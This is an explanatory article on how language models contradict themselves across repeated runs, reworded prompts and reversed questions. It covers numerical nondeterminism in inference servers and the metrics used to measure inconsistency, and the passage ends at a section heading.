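# Types of self-inconsistency in language models and how to measure them

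## What counts as a language model contradicting itself

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of writing to estimate which fragment of text is likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions by making that estimate repeatedly. If someone asks such a model the same question twice, it may give two answers that cannot both be right, which researchers call self-inconsistency. An observer can detect this by comparing the model's answers, without knowing which, if either, is correct.

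A language model can contradict itself in at least three ways. In sampling inconsistency, it answers the same prompt (the text a user sends it) differently on a second run. In paraphrase inconsistency, it changes its answer when the user rewords the question but keeps the meaning. In reversal inconsistency, it gives incompatible answers to a question and its logical reverse.

*Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency* (Ahn and Yin, 2025) gives an example of GPT-4 answering a question and its reverse inconsistently. The question asked for the greatest integer n for which 101 × n² is at most 10,000, with the options A) 7, B) 8, C) 9, D) 10 and E) 11. When asked for the correct answers, GPT-4 gave C, which is right because 101 × 81 is 8,181 and 101 × 100 is 10,100. When asked for the incorrect answers, it gave C, D and E. It therefore listed 9 as both correct and incorrect, and left 7 and 8 off both lists.

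The example dates from March 2025, but newer models still make mistakes on negated prompts. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) covers eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. When a negated prompt required a different answer, they changed their answer only 28.9% to 62.6% of the time, depending on the model.

### From prompt to answer

A language model does not look up a stored reply. It reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and it chooses from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of them. As Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain, the model takes all the tokens so far and computes one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores z into probabilities p that add up to one:

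pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. Suppose there are only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The top token has a probability of 67% at T = 1, 87% at T = 0.5 and 51% at T = 2. The decoder, the part of the system that chooses the token, draws one at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text. The model then scores the whole vocabulary again for the next position.

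Small early differences grow as the model generates a reply. Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible sequences of twenty tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000, and one early draw decides which of them remain possible. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that if every draw carries a 3% risk of an implausible token, a 500-token reply is almost certain to contain one, and the model conditions every later token on it.

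As the temperature T approaches zero, the probability of the leading token approaches 1. Decoding at "temperature 0", also called greedy decoding, therefore means always choosing the most probable next token. In principle it gives the same text every time. That text may not be the model's most probable reply, because greedy decoding chooses each token without considering what can follow it. For example, it chooses an opening token with a probability of 0.6 over one with 0.4. If the best continuation has a probability of 0.5 after the first token and 0.9 after the second, the best reply starting with the first has a probability of 0.30, while the best reply starting with the second has 0.36.

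Greedy decoding also hides how close the probabilities were. If a model gives "C" a probability of 0.51 and "B" 0.49, greedy decoding returns C on every run, whereas two runs sampled at T = 1 disagree about half the time. Since the model is the same in both cases, an inconsistency figure means little without the decoding setting. Many current models no longer let the experimenter choose that setting. According to Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort*, a documentation page for a web framework, the newest Claude models and OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 on reject a request that sets the temperature. Gemini silently ignores the setting, which is worse because a careless experimenter may not notice.

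Every study needs a rule for extracting answers from a model's text before comparing them, because differently worded outputs, such as "The answer is 9" and "n can be at most nine", can give the same answer. For arithmetic tasks, *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) took the first number after "The answer is". *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) told the model to finish with a labelled line reading "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined", then searched for that line and used the last three sentences if the search failed.

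Rules for comparing answers can make a model look more consistent than it is, as well as less. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) treats 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer, which is sensible. For factual questions, however, it grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted and compares the grades, so a model that names two different wrong people counts as agreeing with itself. Ahn and Yin found a simpler version of this problem. Several open-source models often failed to answer in the expected format, so the extraction step returned nothing, and the repeated blanks made the models look consistent.

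### Two prompts and an expected relation

All three kinds of self-inconsistency fit one definition. A model is self-inconsistent on two prompts about the same item, x₁ and x₂, if its answers, f(x₁) and f(x₂), break the expected relation. An item is one underlying question, however it is worded. The answer f(x) is extracted from the model's reply to x. The expected relation is the rule for how the right answers to x₁ and x₂ must be related.

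*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) bases each check on a rule that whenever the inputs satisfy a relation P, the true answers satisfy a relation Q. If the model's answers violate Q, at least one of them must be wrong, although the check doesn't show which. The paper focuses on questions whose answers nobody can yet verify, such as forecasts. To be consistent, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, however the tournament turns out.

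The two relations are simpler for repeats, paraphrases and reversals. GPT-4 gave the answers in the last row of the table below, while the violations in the first two rows are invented for comparison.

| Kind | Change to the prompt | Expected relation | A violation on the integer item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling inconsistency | None | Equal | C on one run, B on the next |
| Paraphrase inconsistency | New wording, same meaning | Equal | C for "the correct ones", B for "the right ones" |
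| Reversal inconsistency | Asks for the logical reverse | Complementary | C as correct; C, D and E as incorrect |

Software engineers had separately developed much the same scheme, which they call metamorphic testing. When testers have no list of correct outputs, they check whether the outputs for related inputs are related in the expected way. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collects 191 rules for how outputs should relate, drawn from 44 papers. For one task, the rules include "no transformation" and "paraphrase text", which should both leave the output equivalent, and "add/remove negation", which should change it.

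Requiring only that the two answers differ is too weak a rule for the integer item, though. GPT-4 would have passed, since C differs from C, D and E. The second answer should be the complement of the first, meaning that the two lists share no option and together cover all five. After an answer of C, the only consistent answer to the reversed question is A, B, D and E. The two rules are equivalent when a question has two possible answers, but not when it has a third. Gu and Chen handle the third answer correctly. When they negate a question, "Yes" should become "No" and vice versa, but "Cannot be determined" should stay the same, because the negation of an undecidable statement is also undecidable.

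The word "not" in a prompt therefore doesn't reliably show how its answer should relate to the original answer. Gu and Chen also ask whether it is "NOT the case that it is NOT true" that cats are mammals. The two negations cancel, so the answer should be the same as for the plain question, and the prompt is a paraphrase under the definitions here. A single negation doesn't always reverse the answer either. *BECEL* (Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz, 2022) gives the example of sorting news by topic, where a sentence about a footballer signing a new contract belongs under sports, and so does its negation.

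The definition also assumes that the two prompts are related as the tester supposes, which has to be checked. A repeat needs no checking because the prompt is identical. With a paraphrase, the tester must check that the meaning has not changed, and with a reversal, that the second question is the exact reverse of the first. Cho and colleagues reviewed 937 apparent violations by hand and judged only about 60% of them to be genuine faults. Most of the false alarms came from limits of the method rather than from the models.

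A tester with access to the model's probabilities can apply the same scheme before the model generates any text. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) write the relations as logical formulas over next-token predictions. The model should accept a given continuation after both of two paraphrases or after neither, and after exactly one of a statement and its negation. Their score can vary by degree, whereas comparing extracted answers shows only agreement or conflict.

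### Inconsistency, error and "self-consistency"

A model can be consistent and wrong, so consistency checks cannot catch an error that the model repeats every time. If it named D as the correct option on every run and under every wording, and listed A, B, C and E as incorrect, it would satisfy all three expected relations, even though that answer implies that 10,100 is less than 10,000.

A good accuracy score does not guarantee consistency either. Jang and colleagues illustrate this with two versions of ten yes/no examples, where the model gets 80% right on each. Its mistakes fall on examples 9 and 10 in one version and on 1 and 2 in the other, so it contradicts itself on four examples out of ten. In general, if the error rates on two versions of a test are e₁ and e₂, the share of contradictory pairs can be as low as the difference between them and as high as their sum. When both error rates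 are 20%, inconsistency can be anywhere from zero to 40%, and accuracy alone is not enough to determine where in that range a model falls.

Some measures combine consistency with accuracy. Gu and Chen built 350 families of questions, each with a base question and four logical reformulations, and counted a model as consistent on a family only if it answered all five correctly. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly and was consistent on 60.3% of the families. This rule wrongly labels a model inconsistent if it gives the same wrong answer five times. That hardly matters here, because in 38.6% of families the model got the base question right and at least one reformulation wrong, which is a real contradiction. The measure would be much harder to interpret for a model with 60% accuracy.

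Different replies also don't contradict each other when a prompt has many good answers. For example, two runs can produce different poems without inconsistency, because the poems aren't expected to relate in any particular way.

The term "self-consistency" also causes confusion because it is best known as the name of a technique for improving answers. Wang and colleagues sample many chains of reasoning for one question (40 in their main experiments), extract the final answer from each, and return the most common one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. If every run gave the same answer, the vote would change nothing, so a large gain from self-consistency decoding is a sign that single runs disagree. The majority answer to one prompt can still conflict with the majority answer to a reworded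 or reversed version. Other papers use "self-consistency" for the stability of a model's explanations, or for the fit between its reasoning and its final answer.

### How researchers have sorted the kinds

An early taxonomy by Jang and colleagues defines consistency as a model's ability to make decisions without contradicting its own beliefs, and divides it into semantic, logical and factual consistency. Semantic consistency means making the same decision for texts with the same meaning, so its failure is paraphrase inconsistency. Logical consistency has four branches. Negational consistency requires different predictions for texts with opposite meanings, and its failure is the closest to the reversal. Symmetric consistency requires the same result when two inputs are swapped. Under transitive consistency, if a model classifies a golden retriever as a dog and dogs as mammals, it must also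 classify the retriever as a mammal. Additive consistency requires that two texts with the same label keep it when joined. The general definition can also include symmetry, transitivity and additivity as expected relations, but they are not among the three kinds at issue here.

That scheme is now dated in two ways. It includes factual consistency, meaning agreement with known facts or a given source, which is nearly the same as correctness. It also leaves out consistency across repeated runs, which is unsurprising for 2022 because Jang and colleagues mostly tested classifiers, which normally return the same label for the same input.

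In *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) surveyed work since 2019 and found no common definition of consistency, and some definitions that contradicted one another. They divided the field into logical or formal consistency, which follows rules of logic, and nonlogical or informal consistency, which includes keeping the same moral values across situations. Their more useful distinction for measurement is between input-based sampling, where the tester varies the prompt, and output-based sampling, where the tester repeats it. They warn that repeating a prompt at a high temperature can inflate inconsistency, because it makes the model produce tokens it normally would not.

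Ahn and Yin, also writing in 2025, distinguish Randomness Inconsistency between repeats of a prompt, Paraphrase Inconsistency between rewordings, and Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency (PRIN) between a prompt and its reversal. They also devised a score for PRIN. They attribute the first type to random draws and rounding errors, the second to a shifted probability distribution, and the third to difficulty with negation. These explanations are hypotheses that need their own evidence. Anyone can see from two prompts whether the second repeats, rewords or reverses the first, but rewording may not be the cause when the answers to two wordings conflict, since two runs of the same wording can conflict as well.

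## Different answers to the same prompt

How often a model gives different answers to the same prompt depends heavily on the model and the question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) ran each prompt five times on a set of leading models. On prompts about escalating a conflict, all five answers were the same 43% of the time, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of those prompts, the five answers included both a nuclear and a non-nuclear option. On prompts about nuclear proliferation, every model gave five identical answers at least 97% of the time.

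A model can give different answers to the same prompt for two reasons. The decoder samples tokens at random by design, and the hardware introduces small, unintended differences in the computed scores from one run to the next. A tester studying the model has to distinguish these two sources, because the hardware differences depend on the server as well as the model.

### Deliberate randomness

At any temperature above zero, the decoder picks each token using a pseudo-random number generator, a program that turns a starting number (the seed) into a fixed sequence of random-looking numbers. The same seed and token probabilities therefore produce the same text. Moderate randomness has little effect on accuracy for some tasks. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024) found no significant change on multiple-choice questions between temperatures of 0 and 1, but the model it tested performed poorly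 on mathematics and programming at 1.5.

Fixing the seed or setting the temperature to 0 is not enough in practice to make every run identical, though in principle either should be. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) did both in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, running five models ten times on eight tasks. On college mathematics questions, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs for only 50% of the questions, and the same text for none. On an easier task, deciding whether a path ends where it began, it gave the same answer every time for 99.6% of the questions and the same text for 46%. Models that wrote longer replies were less consistent. The variation disappeared when the team ran Llama-3-8B on its own machines without the usual techniques for serving many users quickly, which suggests that the serving software was the cause.

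### How a rounding difference becomes a different answer

The process starts when a computer rounds the result of each addition to a limited number of digits, so the total can depend on the order in which it adds the numbers. Many models run in a 16-bit format called BF16, in which the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just over half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds to 1. In the more precise 32-bit format, FP32, both orders give the same total.

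Computing a logit involves many long sums of this kind. To keep the processor busy, the program splits each sum into parts, adds up the parts in parallel and combines the results. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the program splits the sums. The number of people using the service at the same time can therefore change the order of the additions, which can change the last digits of the logits.

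Yuan and colleagues attributed the changing order to the timing of parallel threads on the graphics processor (GPU). In September 2025, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted that explanation and showed that it was incomplete. The lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time. When it computed a single row alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048, the results differed. The computation is repeatable if the whole batch is the same, but a user can't control the rest of the batch.

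These small differences can change the output when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" had a probability of 49.75% in one run and "have" had 43.91%. In another run, with identical text up to that point, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%, so greedy decoding picked a different word.

After that the texts diverge, because the model conditions every later token on the word it generated. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two outputs typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but almost no consecutive tokens matched after it. Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 responses gave his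 birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

Queens is in New York City, so those two texts don't contradict each other. Most changes to the text don't change the answer. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 1,319 school mathematics problems to two models with greedy decoding and changed only the load on the server. The text changed on 790 problems for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 484 for Llama-3.1-70B, but the final answer changed on only 33 and 16. Both models solve about 94% of these problems, so harder questions would probably produce more changed answers. Longer reasoning also gives near-ties more chances to occur. Yuan and colleagues ran a small reasoning model under twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, and its text diverged on over 90% of problems in BF16 and on 2.2% in FP32.

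### Making runs repeatable

Engineers can remove the accidental variation by making the program add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With that change, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's Feynman texts were identical. However, the change slows generation. In a separate test, the lab's deterministic version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. The widely used serving programs vLLM and SGLang now offer deterministic modes, and Xin and colleagues found that these take 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as normal. Their own system fixes only the few choices through which the batch affects the arithmetic, and takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to a constant size. Gond and colleagues' system generates text quickly, rechecks it in a fixed order and redoes any part that fails.

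A deterministic mode does not guarantee identical logits on every model. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) define inference as deterministic if two requests with the same prompt, starting state of the random generator, model, software and hardware get bit-for-bit identical logits at every position that both reach. By that test, vLLM's deterministic mode matched on every comparison for Llama 3.1 8B but on only 193 of 296 batch comparisons for Gemma 3 4B with one of its two settings. This standard is strict, since a difference in the last bit of a logit seldom changes the chosen token.

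Determinism is compatible with random sampling. Xin and colleagues generated 512 replies at temperature 1 with fixed seeds and reproduced all of them exactly under different server loads. Testers can isolate numerical effects by fixing the seed and varying the load, and the effects of random draws by varying the seed on a deterministic server. Those who test a model through a commercial service usually can't control the batch or the hardware, so they measure a mixture of both effects.

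### Measuring disagreement

Suppose a tester runs a prompt ten times and gets answer A seven times, B twice and C once. The simplest measure divides the number of distinct answers by the number of runs, which gives 3/10 = 0.30. Ahn and Yin score Randomness Inconsistency this way, with five runs.

Another measure is same-prompt disagreement, the chance that two runs give different answers. If the model gives answer i with probability pᵢ, two independent runs both give it with probability pᵢ², so

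D = 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ²

Using the observed shares as the probabilities gives 1 − (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.46. This estimate is slightly too low because it includes pairing each run with itself. Counting only pairs of different runs corrects this. Ten runs form 45 such pairs, of which 21 agree on A and one agrees on B. The other 23 disagree, so the estimate is 23/45, or 0.51.

Entropy measures how unpredictable the answer is:

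H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The entropy of the answers is zero if every run agrees and one bit if the runs divide evenly between two answers. For a 7–2–1 split among three answers, it is 1.16 bits.

| Split of ten runs | Distinct answers ÷ runs | Share of pairs that disagree | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 9–1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 5–5 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| 7–2–1 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 1.16 |

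The distinct-answer score is the weakest of the three. It gives the same 0.20 to a model that gave the same answer in nine of ten runs and to one that split its ten runs evenly between two answers. It also depends on the number of runs. A perfectly consistent model scores 0.10 with ten runs and 0.20 with five. If a model's true probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, its expected score is 0.42 with five runs, 0.25 with ten and 0.03 with a hundred. The 1,000 Feynman runs produced 80 distinct texts, which gives a misleadingly low score of 0.08. The most common text appeared only 78 times, so two runs picked at random differ at least 92% of the time.

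Pairwise disagreement and entropy rank the last two rows of the table differently because entropy gives more weight to rare answers. This also makes entropy harder to estimate, since a rare answer may not appear in a small sample. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) grouped free-text replies by meaning and found that the usual entropy estimate from ten runs was too low on average. One correction uses the number of answers that appeared only once to estimate how many different answers the model can give. In the 7–2–1 split, one run in ten gave such an answer, so the number of observed answers, three, is divided by 0.9, which gives an estimate of about 3.3. The correction fails if every run gives a different answer, because the divisor is then zero.

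The pair count doesn't have this problem. If the runs are independent, it is correct on average for any number of runs from two up, though it is noisy in small samples. It also has the same units as the rate at which two differently worded prompts disagree, so it is the natural baseline for that comparison.

Another common statistic, the share of prompts on which all runs agree, falls as the number of runs rises. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, all its runs will agree 59% of the time with five runs and 35% with ten. The 43% for escalation prompts and the 50% for GPT-4o are therefore not comparable. Krippendorff's alpha, also common, compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance given the overall mix of answers, and equals 1 for perfect agreement. Over ten runs at temperature 0.2, *Prompt changes that raise individual-level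 agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) found values of at least 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, but 0.60 for GPT-5.4-mini on one of its two surveys. Alpha can be low even when runs almost always agree, if nearly all the answers are the same option, because chance alone would then produce very little disagreement. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* found this for its proliferation prompts.

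Testers should calculate same-prompt disagreement for each item and then average it. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) calculate chance agreement on yes/no questions as q² + (1 − q)², where q is the share of "yes" answers across all questions of a given size. This is a reasonable reference for chance, but it cannot replace repeated runs. If a model always answers "yes" to half the questions and always "no" to the other half, q is 0.5 and chance agreement is 50%, even though the model gives the same answer every time a question is repeated.

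### What temperature 0 hides

Greedy decoding hides a model's uncertainty without removing it, as the earlier example with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 showed. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) adds that over a long chain of reasoning, greedy decoding can commit the model to early choices that don't reflect its wider range of answers.

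Suppose a model answers two questions with a single token each. Its most likely answer has a probability of 0.99 on the first question and 0.70 on the second, with one alternative in each case. At temperature 1, same-prompt disagreement is 0.02 on the first question and 0.42 on the second. At temperature 0 it is zero on both, because rounding errors are normally far too small to close either gap. Rounding causes disagreement only when the top answers are nearly tied, so disagreement at temperature 0 is not proportional to disagreement under sampling. To measure the model's uncertainty, a tester has to sample answers or read the probabilities directly.

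### When several answers are right

None of these measures shows whether variety is a fault. A 7–2–1 split has the same entropy whether the three answers conflict or are all acceptable. One of the datasets that McCabe and colleagues used includes questions with up to 722 acceptable kinds of answer, and a model that could produce them all could score very high on entropy without making a mistake. The same applies to the steps a model takes, since two routes to the same answer don't contradict each other. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) counts the different sequences of actions that AI agents take on repeated runs of a task. By this count, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most consistent of four models, with 2.3 sequences.

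An early study, *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2023), tested OpenAI models on continuing number sequences that fit more than one rule. The sequence 7, 11, 15 continues with 19 if each term is 4x + 3, but with 15 under another rule on the list given to the models. Inconsistency is harder to judge here because a model that answers 19 on one run and 15 on the next is right both times.

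Bartsch and colleagues therefore tested whether the answers were compatible, not whether they were equal. They asked for the next number in a sequence in one conversation and for the rule in another, then checked whether the rule produced that number. With greedy decoding, it did 67% of the time for text-davinci-003, 75% for GPT-3.5 and 82% for GPT-4. The researchers estimate that picking independently among valid answers would have given between 8.5% and 15%.

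Models can agree in this way and still have other answers available. The researchers could read token probabilities for text-davinci-003, and they found that it almost always ranked the other correct continuations above every incorrect one. This ranking doesn't show how often those alternatives would appear in sampled runs, but it does show that a model that gives a fixed answer at temperature 0 can also favour other answers.

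For ambiguous items, then, two runs can give different answers without being inconsistent. The tester can either check whether the answers are compatible, as Bartsch and colleagues did, or change the question so that it has only one right answer. For example, if the prompt lists the permitted rules and asks whether 19 could come next, "yes" on one run and "no" on another contradict each other.

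## Different answers to reworded prompts

Rewording a set of questions can leave a model's average score almost unchanged while changing its answers to many of them. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) examines four AI systems that answer questions about microscope images of tissue. Paraphrasing the questions had no detectable effect on any system's accuracy but changed between 8% and 23% of the answers. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would miss that a doctor's choice of words could affect the diagnosis.

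### What a paraphrase must keep

A paraphrase has to keep the right answer and the information needed to find it. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) uses this test to decide whether a change to a prompt preserves its meaning. Keeping the answer alone isn't enough, because "What is the square root of 81?" has the same answer as the integer question about 101 × n² but isn't a paraphrase of it.

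Several other changes also pass this test, so it doesn't single out paraphrases:

| Change | Example on the integer item |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "What is the largest integer n such that 101 × n² does not exceed 10,000?" |
| Word-level noise | "the great est integre n" |
| Padding | Five quotation marks before and after the question |
| Answer format | Options numbered 1 to 5 instead of lettered A to E |
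| Added context | "You are an expert mathematician", placed before the question |

Only the paraphrase rewrites the question in ordinary language and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. The other changes can affect a model in ways that have little to do with how it understands the question. For example, on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, word-level noise cut Qwen-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model often copied the broken words into its code, which then failed to run even when the logic was right.

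Noise can also unintentionally change a question's meaning. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 check 2,400 noisy questions, and it found five that had lost crucial information. For example, splitting "greater than" can break a comparison, and deleting "of" or "to" can make a quantity ambiguous.

### Making and checking paraphrases

Researchers usually have a language model write the paraphrases, which produces thousands cheaply, but the model may change the meaning. Faghih and colleagues guarded against this in several steps. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote each question, following either a tip about structure, such as reordering the clauses, or a requested tone, such as formal or casual. A program then discarded rewrites too close to the original, keeping only those for which the number of shared words divided by the length of the shorter text was below 0.8. If the shorter text had ten words, the two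 could share at most seven.

GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each remaining rewrite had the same meaning and assumptions as the original. Another model, trained to estimate whether one text follows from another, checked each pair in both directions with a threshold of 0.75. Checking both directions catches lost details. For example, "Anna bought three red apples" implies "Anna bought three apples", but not the reverse, so a rewrite that dropped the colour should fail in one direction.

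Finally, five people read about 1,250 pairs and judged whether the two questions in each pair had exactly the same meaning. They agreed with the automatic checks on 92.4% of pairs from GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, and 98.0% of those from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

Even a small share of faulty paraphrases matters, because each question has several. If 7.6% of the GSM8K paraphrases were faulty and these were spread randomly across questions, nearly half of all questions with eight paraphrases would have at least one that was faulty. A measure that requires a correct answer to every wording would then count many of the tester's mistakes as the model's.

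### Measuring the changes

One simple measure is how often the model gives its most common answer. Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, call this Paraphrase Consistency, or PC@k. If a model gives the answers a₁ to aₖ to k paraphrases of a question, then

PC@k = maxₐ #{i : aᵢ = a} / k

where # counts the paraphrases that received the answer a. If six of ten paraphrases get the same answer, PC@10 is 0.6. A wrong answer can score highly too. When Flouro and Chadwick compressed a small Qwen3 model, its score on "What is the largest planet?" rose from 0.2 to 0.6, because it now answered "the sun" six times out of ten.

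Faghih and colleagues mainly compare whether the answers are correct. They take the model's most common result across the wordings and compare it with the result for the original wording. The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which these differ. Two flip rates show the direction of the change:

P(majority wrong | original right) and P(majority right | original wrong)

They also calculate the share of questions that the model gets right under at least one wording, and the share it gets right under all of them. If cᵢⱼ is 1 when the model answers question i correctly under wording j, and 0 otherwise, then for N questions

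A_any = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ cᵢⱼ

A_all = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ cᵢⱼ

In the invented example below, the right answer to all five questions is A.

| Question | Original | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Rewording 3 | Rewording 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A | A |
| 2 | A | B | B | B | A |
| 3 | B | A | A | A | A |
| 4 | A | A | A | A | C |
| 5 | B | C | B | C | C |

Every column has three correct answers, so accuracy is 60% under every wording. However, the model gets four of the five questions (80%) right under at least one wording and only one (20%) right under all of them. Its majority result differs from its original result on questions 2 and 3, a mismatch rate of 40%. By majority, it loses one of the three questions it originally got right and gains one of the two it got wrong. The average PC@5, counting the original as one of the five wordings, is 0.76.

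Accuracy stays the same when rewording the prompts corrects as many answers as it makes wrong, as in Jang and colleagues' example of two tests with equal scores. The change in accuracy is the share of answers that become right minus the share that become wrong, whereas the mismatch rate is the sum of the two.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warned in *ProSA* that average scores can hide such changes. For each question, they proposed measuring the share of prompt pairs in which one prompt gets a right answer and the other a wrong one. This share averages 0.28 in the example, and its baseline is how often two answers to the same prompt differ in correctness.

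Every measure based on correctness counts question 5 as perfectly stable, although the model switches between B and C. A flip rate based on the answers would count that switch. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), two models each changed about 19.5% of their answers under one kind of prompt change, but Qwen2.5-7B lost 6 points of accuracy and GPT-4.1-Nano lost 8. More of Qwen's changes than GPT's were from one wrong answer to another.

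A tester who can read the model's probabilities can also detect changes that don't show up in the answer. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, take the reply yⱼ that a model gave to prompt xⱼ and calculate how probable the same reply would be after another prompt, xᵢ. For each pair, their index uses

|log P(yⱼ | xᵢ) − log P(yⱼ | xⱼ)| / Lⱼ

where Lⱼ is the number of tokens in the reply, and then averages over all pairs. The result is zero only if rewording leaves the probability of every reply unchanged. The index works for free text as well as for multiple-choice questions, but many commercial services don't provide the probabilities it needs.

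### Stable averages, unstable questions

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on four sets of questions. They used greedy decoding to remove sampling noise, although that doesn't prove that the wording caused every change. Average accuracy across the wordings was usually within five points of accuracy on the original questions, and the largest difference was 7.3 points. The mismatch rate reached 23%, but the highest rates came from two small Qwen-3 models. GPT-4.1's rate ranged from 3% on GSM8K to 14% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

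Qwen-3 1.7B's gains and losses on TruthfulQA cancelled exactly. Its original and majority results each got 16.9% of the questions right, but they differed on 23.1% of the questions. Stronger models show the same effect on a smaller scale. GPT-4.1 originally got 76.3% of the TruthfulQA questions right. Its majority results were wrong on 5.8% of those questions and right on 13.5% of the others. That is about 4.4% of all questions lost and 3.2% gained, a net fall of 1.2 points.

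| GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA | Correct |
|---|---|
| At least one wording | 85.7% |
| Original wording | 76.3% |
| Average over wordings | 73.7% |
| All wordings | 58.5% |

The top and bottom rows depend on how many wordings are tried, just as the share of prompts on which all runs agree depends on the number of runs. A new wording can widen the gap between the two rows but never narrow it, so these figures are not comparable across studies that use different numbers of paraphrases.

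If a model answers at least one wording of a question correctly, Faghih and colleagues infer that it knows the answer but doesn't reliably retrieve it. They tested this by asking seven models to paraphrase each SimpleQA question before answering it. Six gave more correct answers, but some did so mainly by attempting more questions. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. GPT-4.1's result is better evidence for the inference, because its correct answers rose by 2.4 percentage points with almost no extra errors.

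Some mismatches aren't contradictions, because responses to factual questions can also be graded "not attempted". Qwen-3 1.7B got only about 1% of the SimpleQA questions right, so nearly all of its 21.8% mismatch rate on that benchmark must come from switching between a wrong answer and no answer. A model that names the wrong person under one wording and declines to answer under another is unreliable, but it hasn't given two incompatible answers.

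On mathematics problems, comparing only correctness hides changes from one wrong number to another. When Qwen-3 0.6B answered two random wordings of the same GSM8K problem, its answers differed in correctness 23% of the time and in the number given 42% of the time. For GPT-4.1, which makes few mistakes, the figures were 8% and 10%.

Faulty paraphrases probably account for some of the apparent inconsistency. On GSM8K, all 13 models' average accuracy was 3.3 to 6.4 points lower across the wordings than on the original questions. Strong and weak models would lose similar amounts if a few per cent of the paraphrases no longer had the original answer, though memorising the original wording could also cause the loss. When the team kept only paraphrases that GPT-5 also approved, GPT-4.1-mini's mismatch rate fell from 2.7% to 1.4% and GPT-4.1's from 3.1% to 2.0%, while Qwen-3 0.6B's rose slightly,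 from 17.7% to 18.8%. Bad paraphrases therefore can't explain Qwen-3 0.6B's inconsistency, but they may explain much of the small amount seen in the strong models.

Larger models were generally more consistent. Within the Qwen-3 family, the mismatch rate on GSM8K fell from 17.7% for the smallest model to 4.1% for the largest. Letting a model reason at length before answering improved consistency on average. For the 8B model, it cut the mismatch rate on TruthfulQA from 15.7% to 8.0% but raised it on SimpleQA from 16.3% to 20.2%. Reasoning may help less on questions about obscure facts, which the model has either memorized or not.

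### Paraphrases compared with other changes

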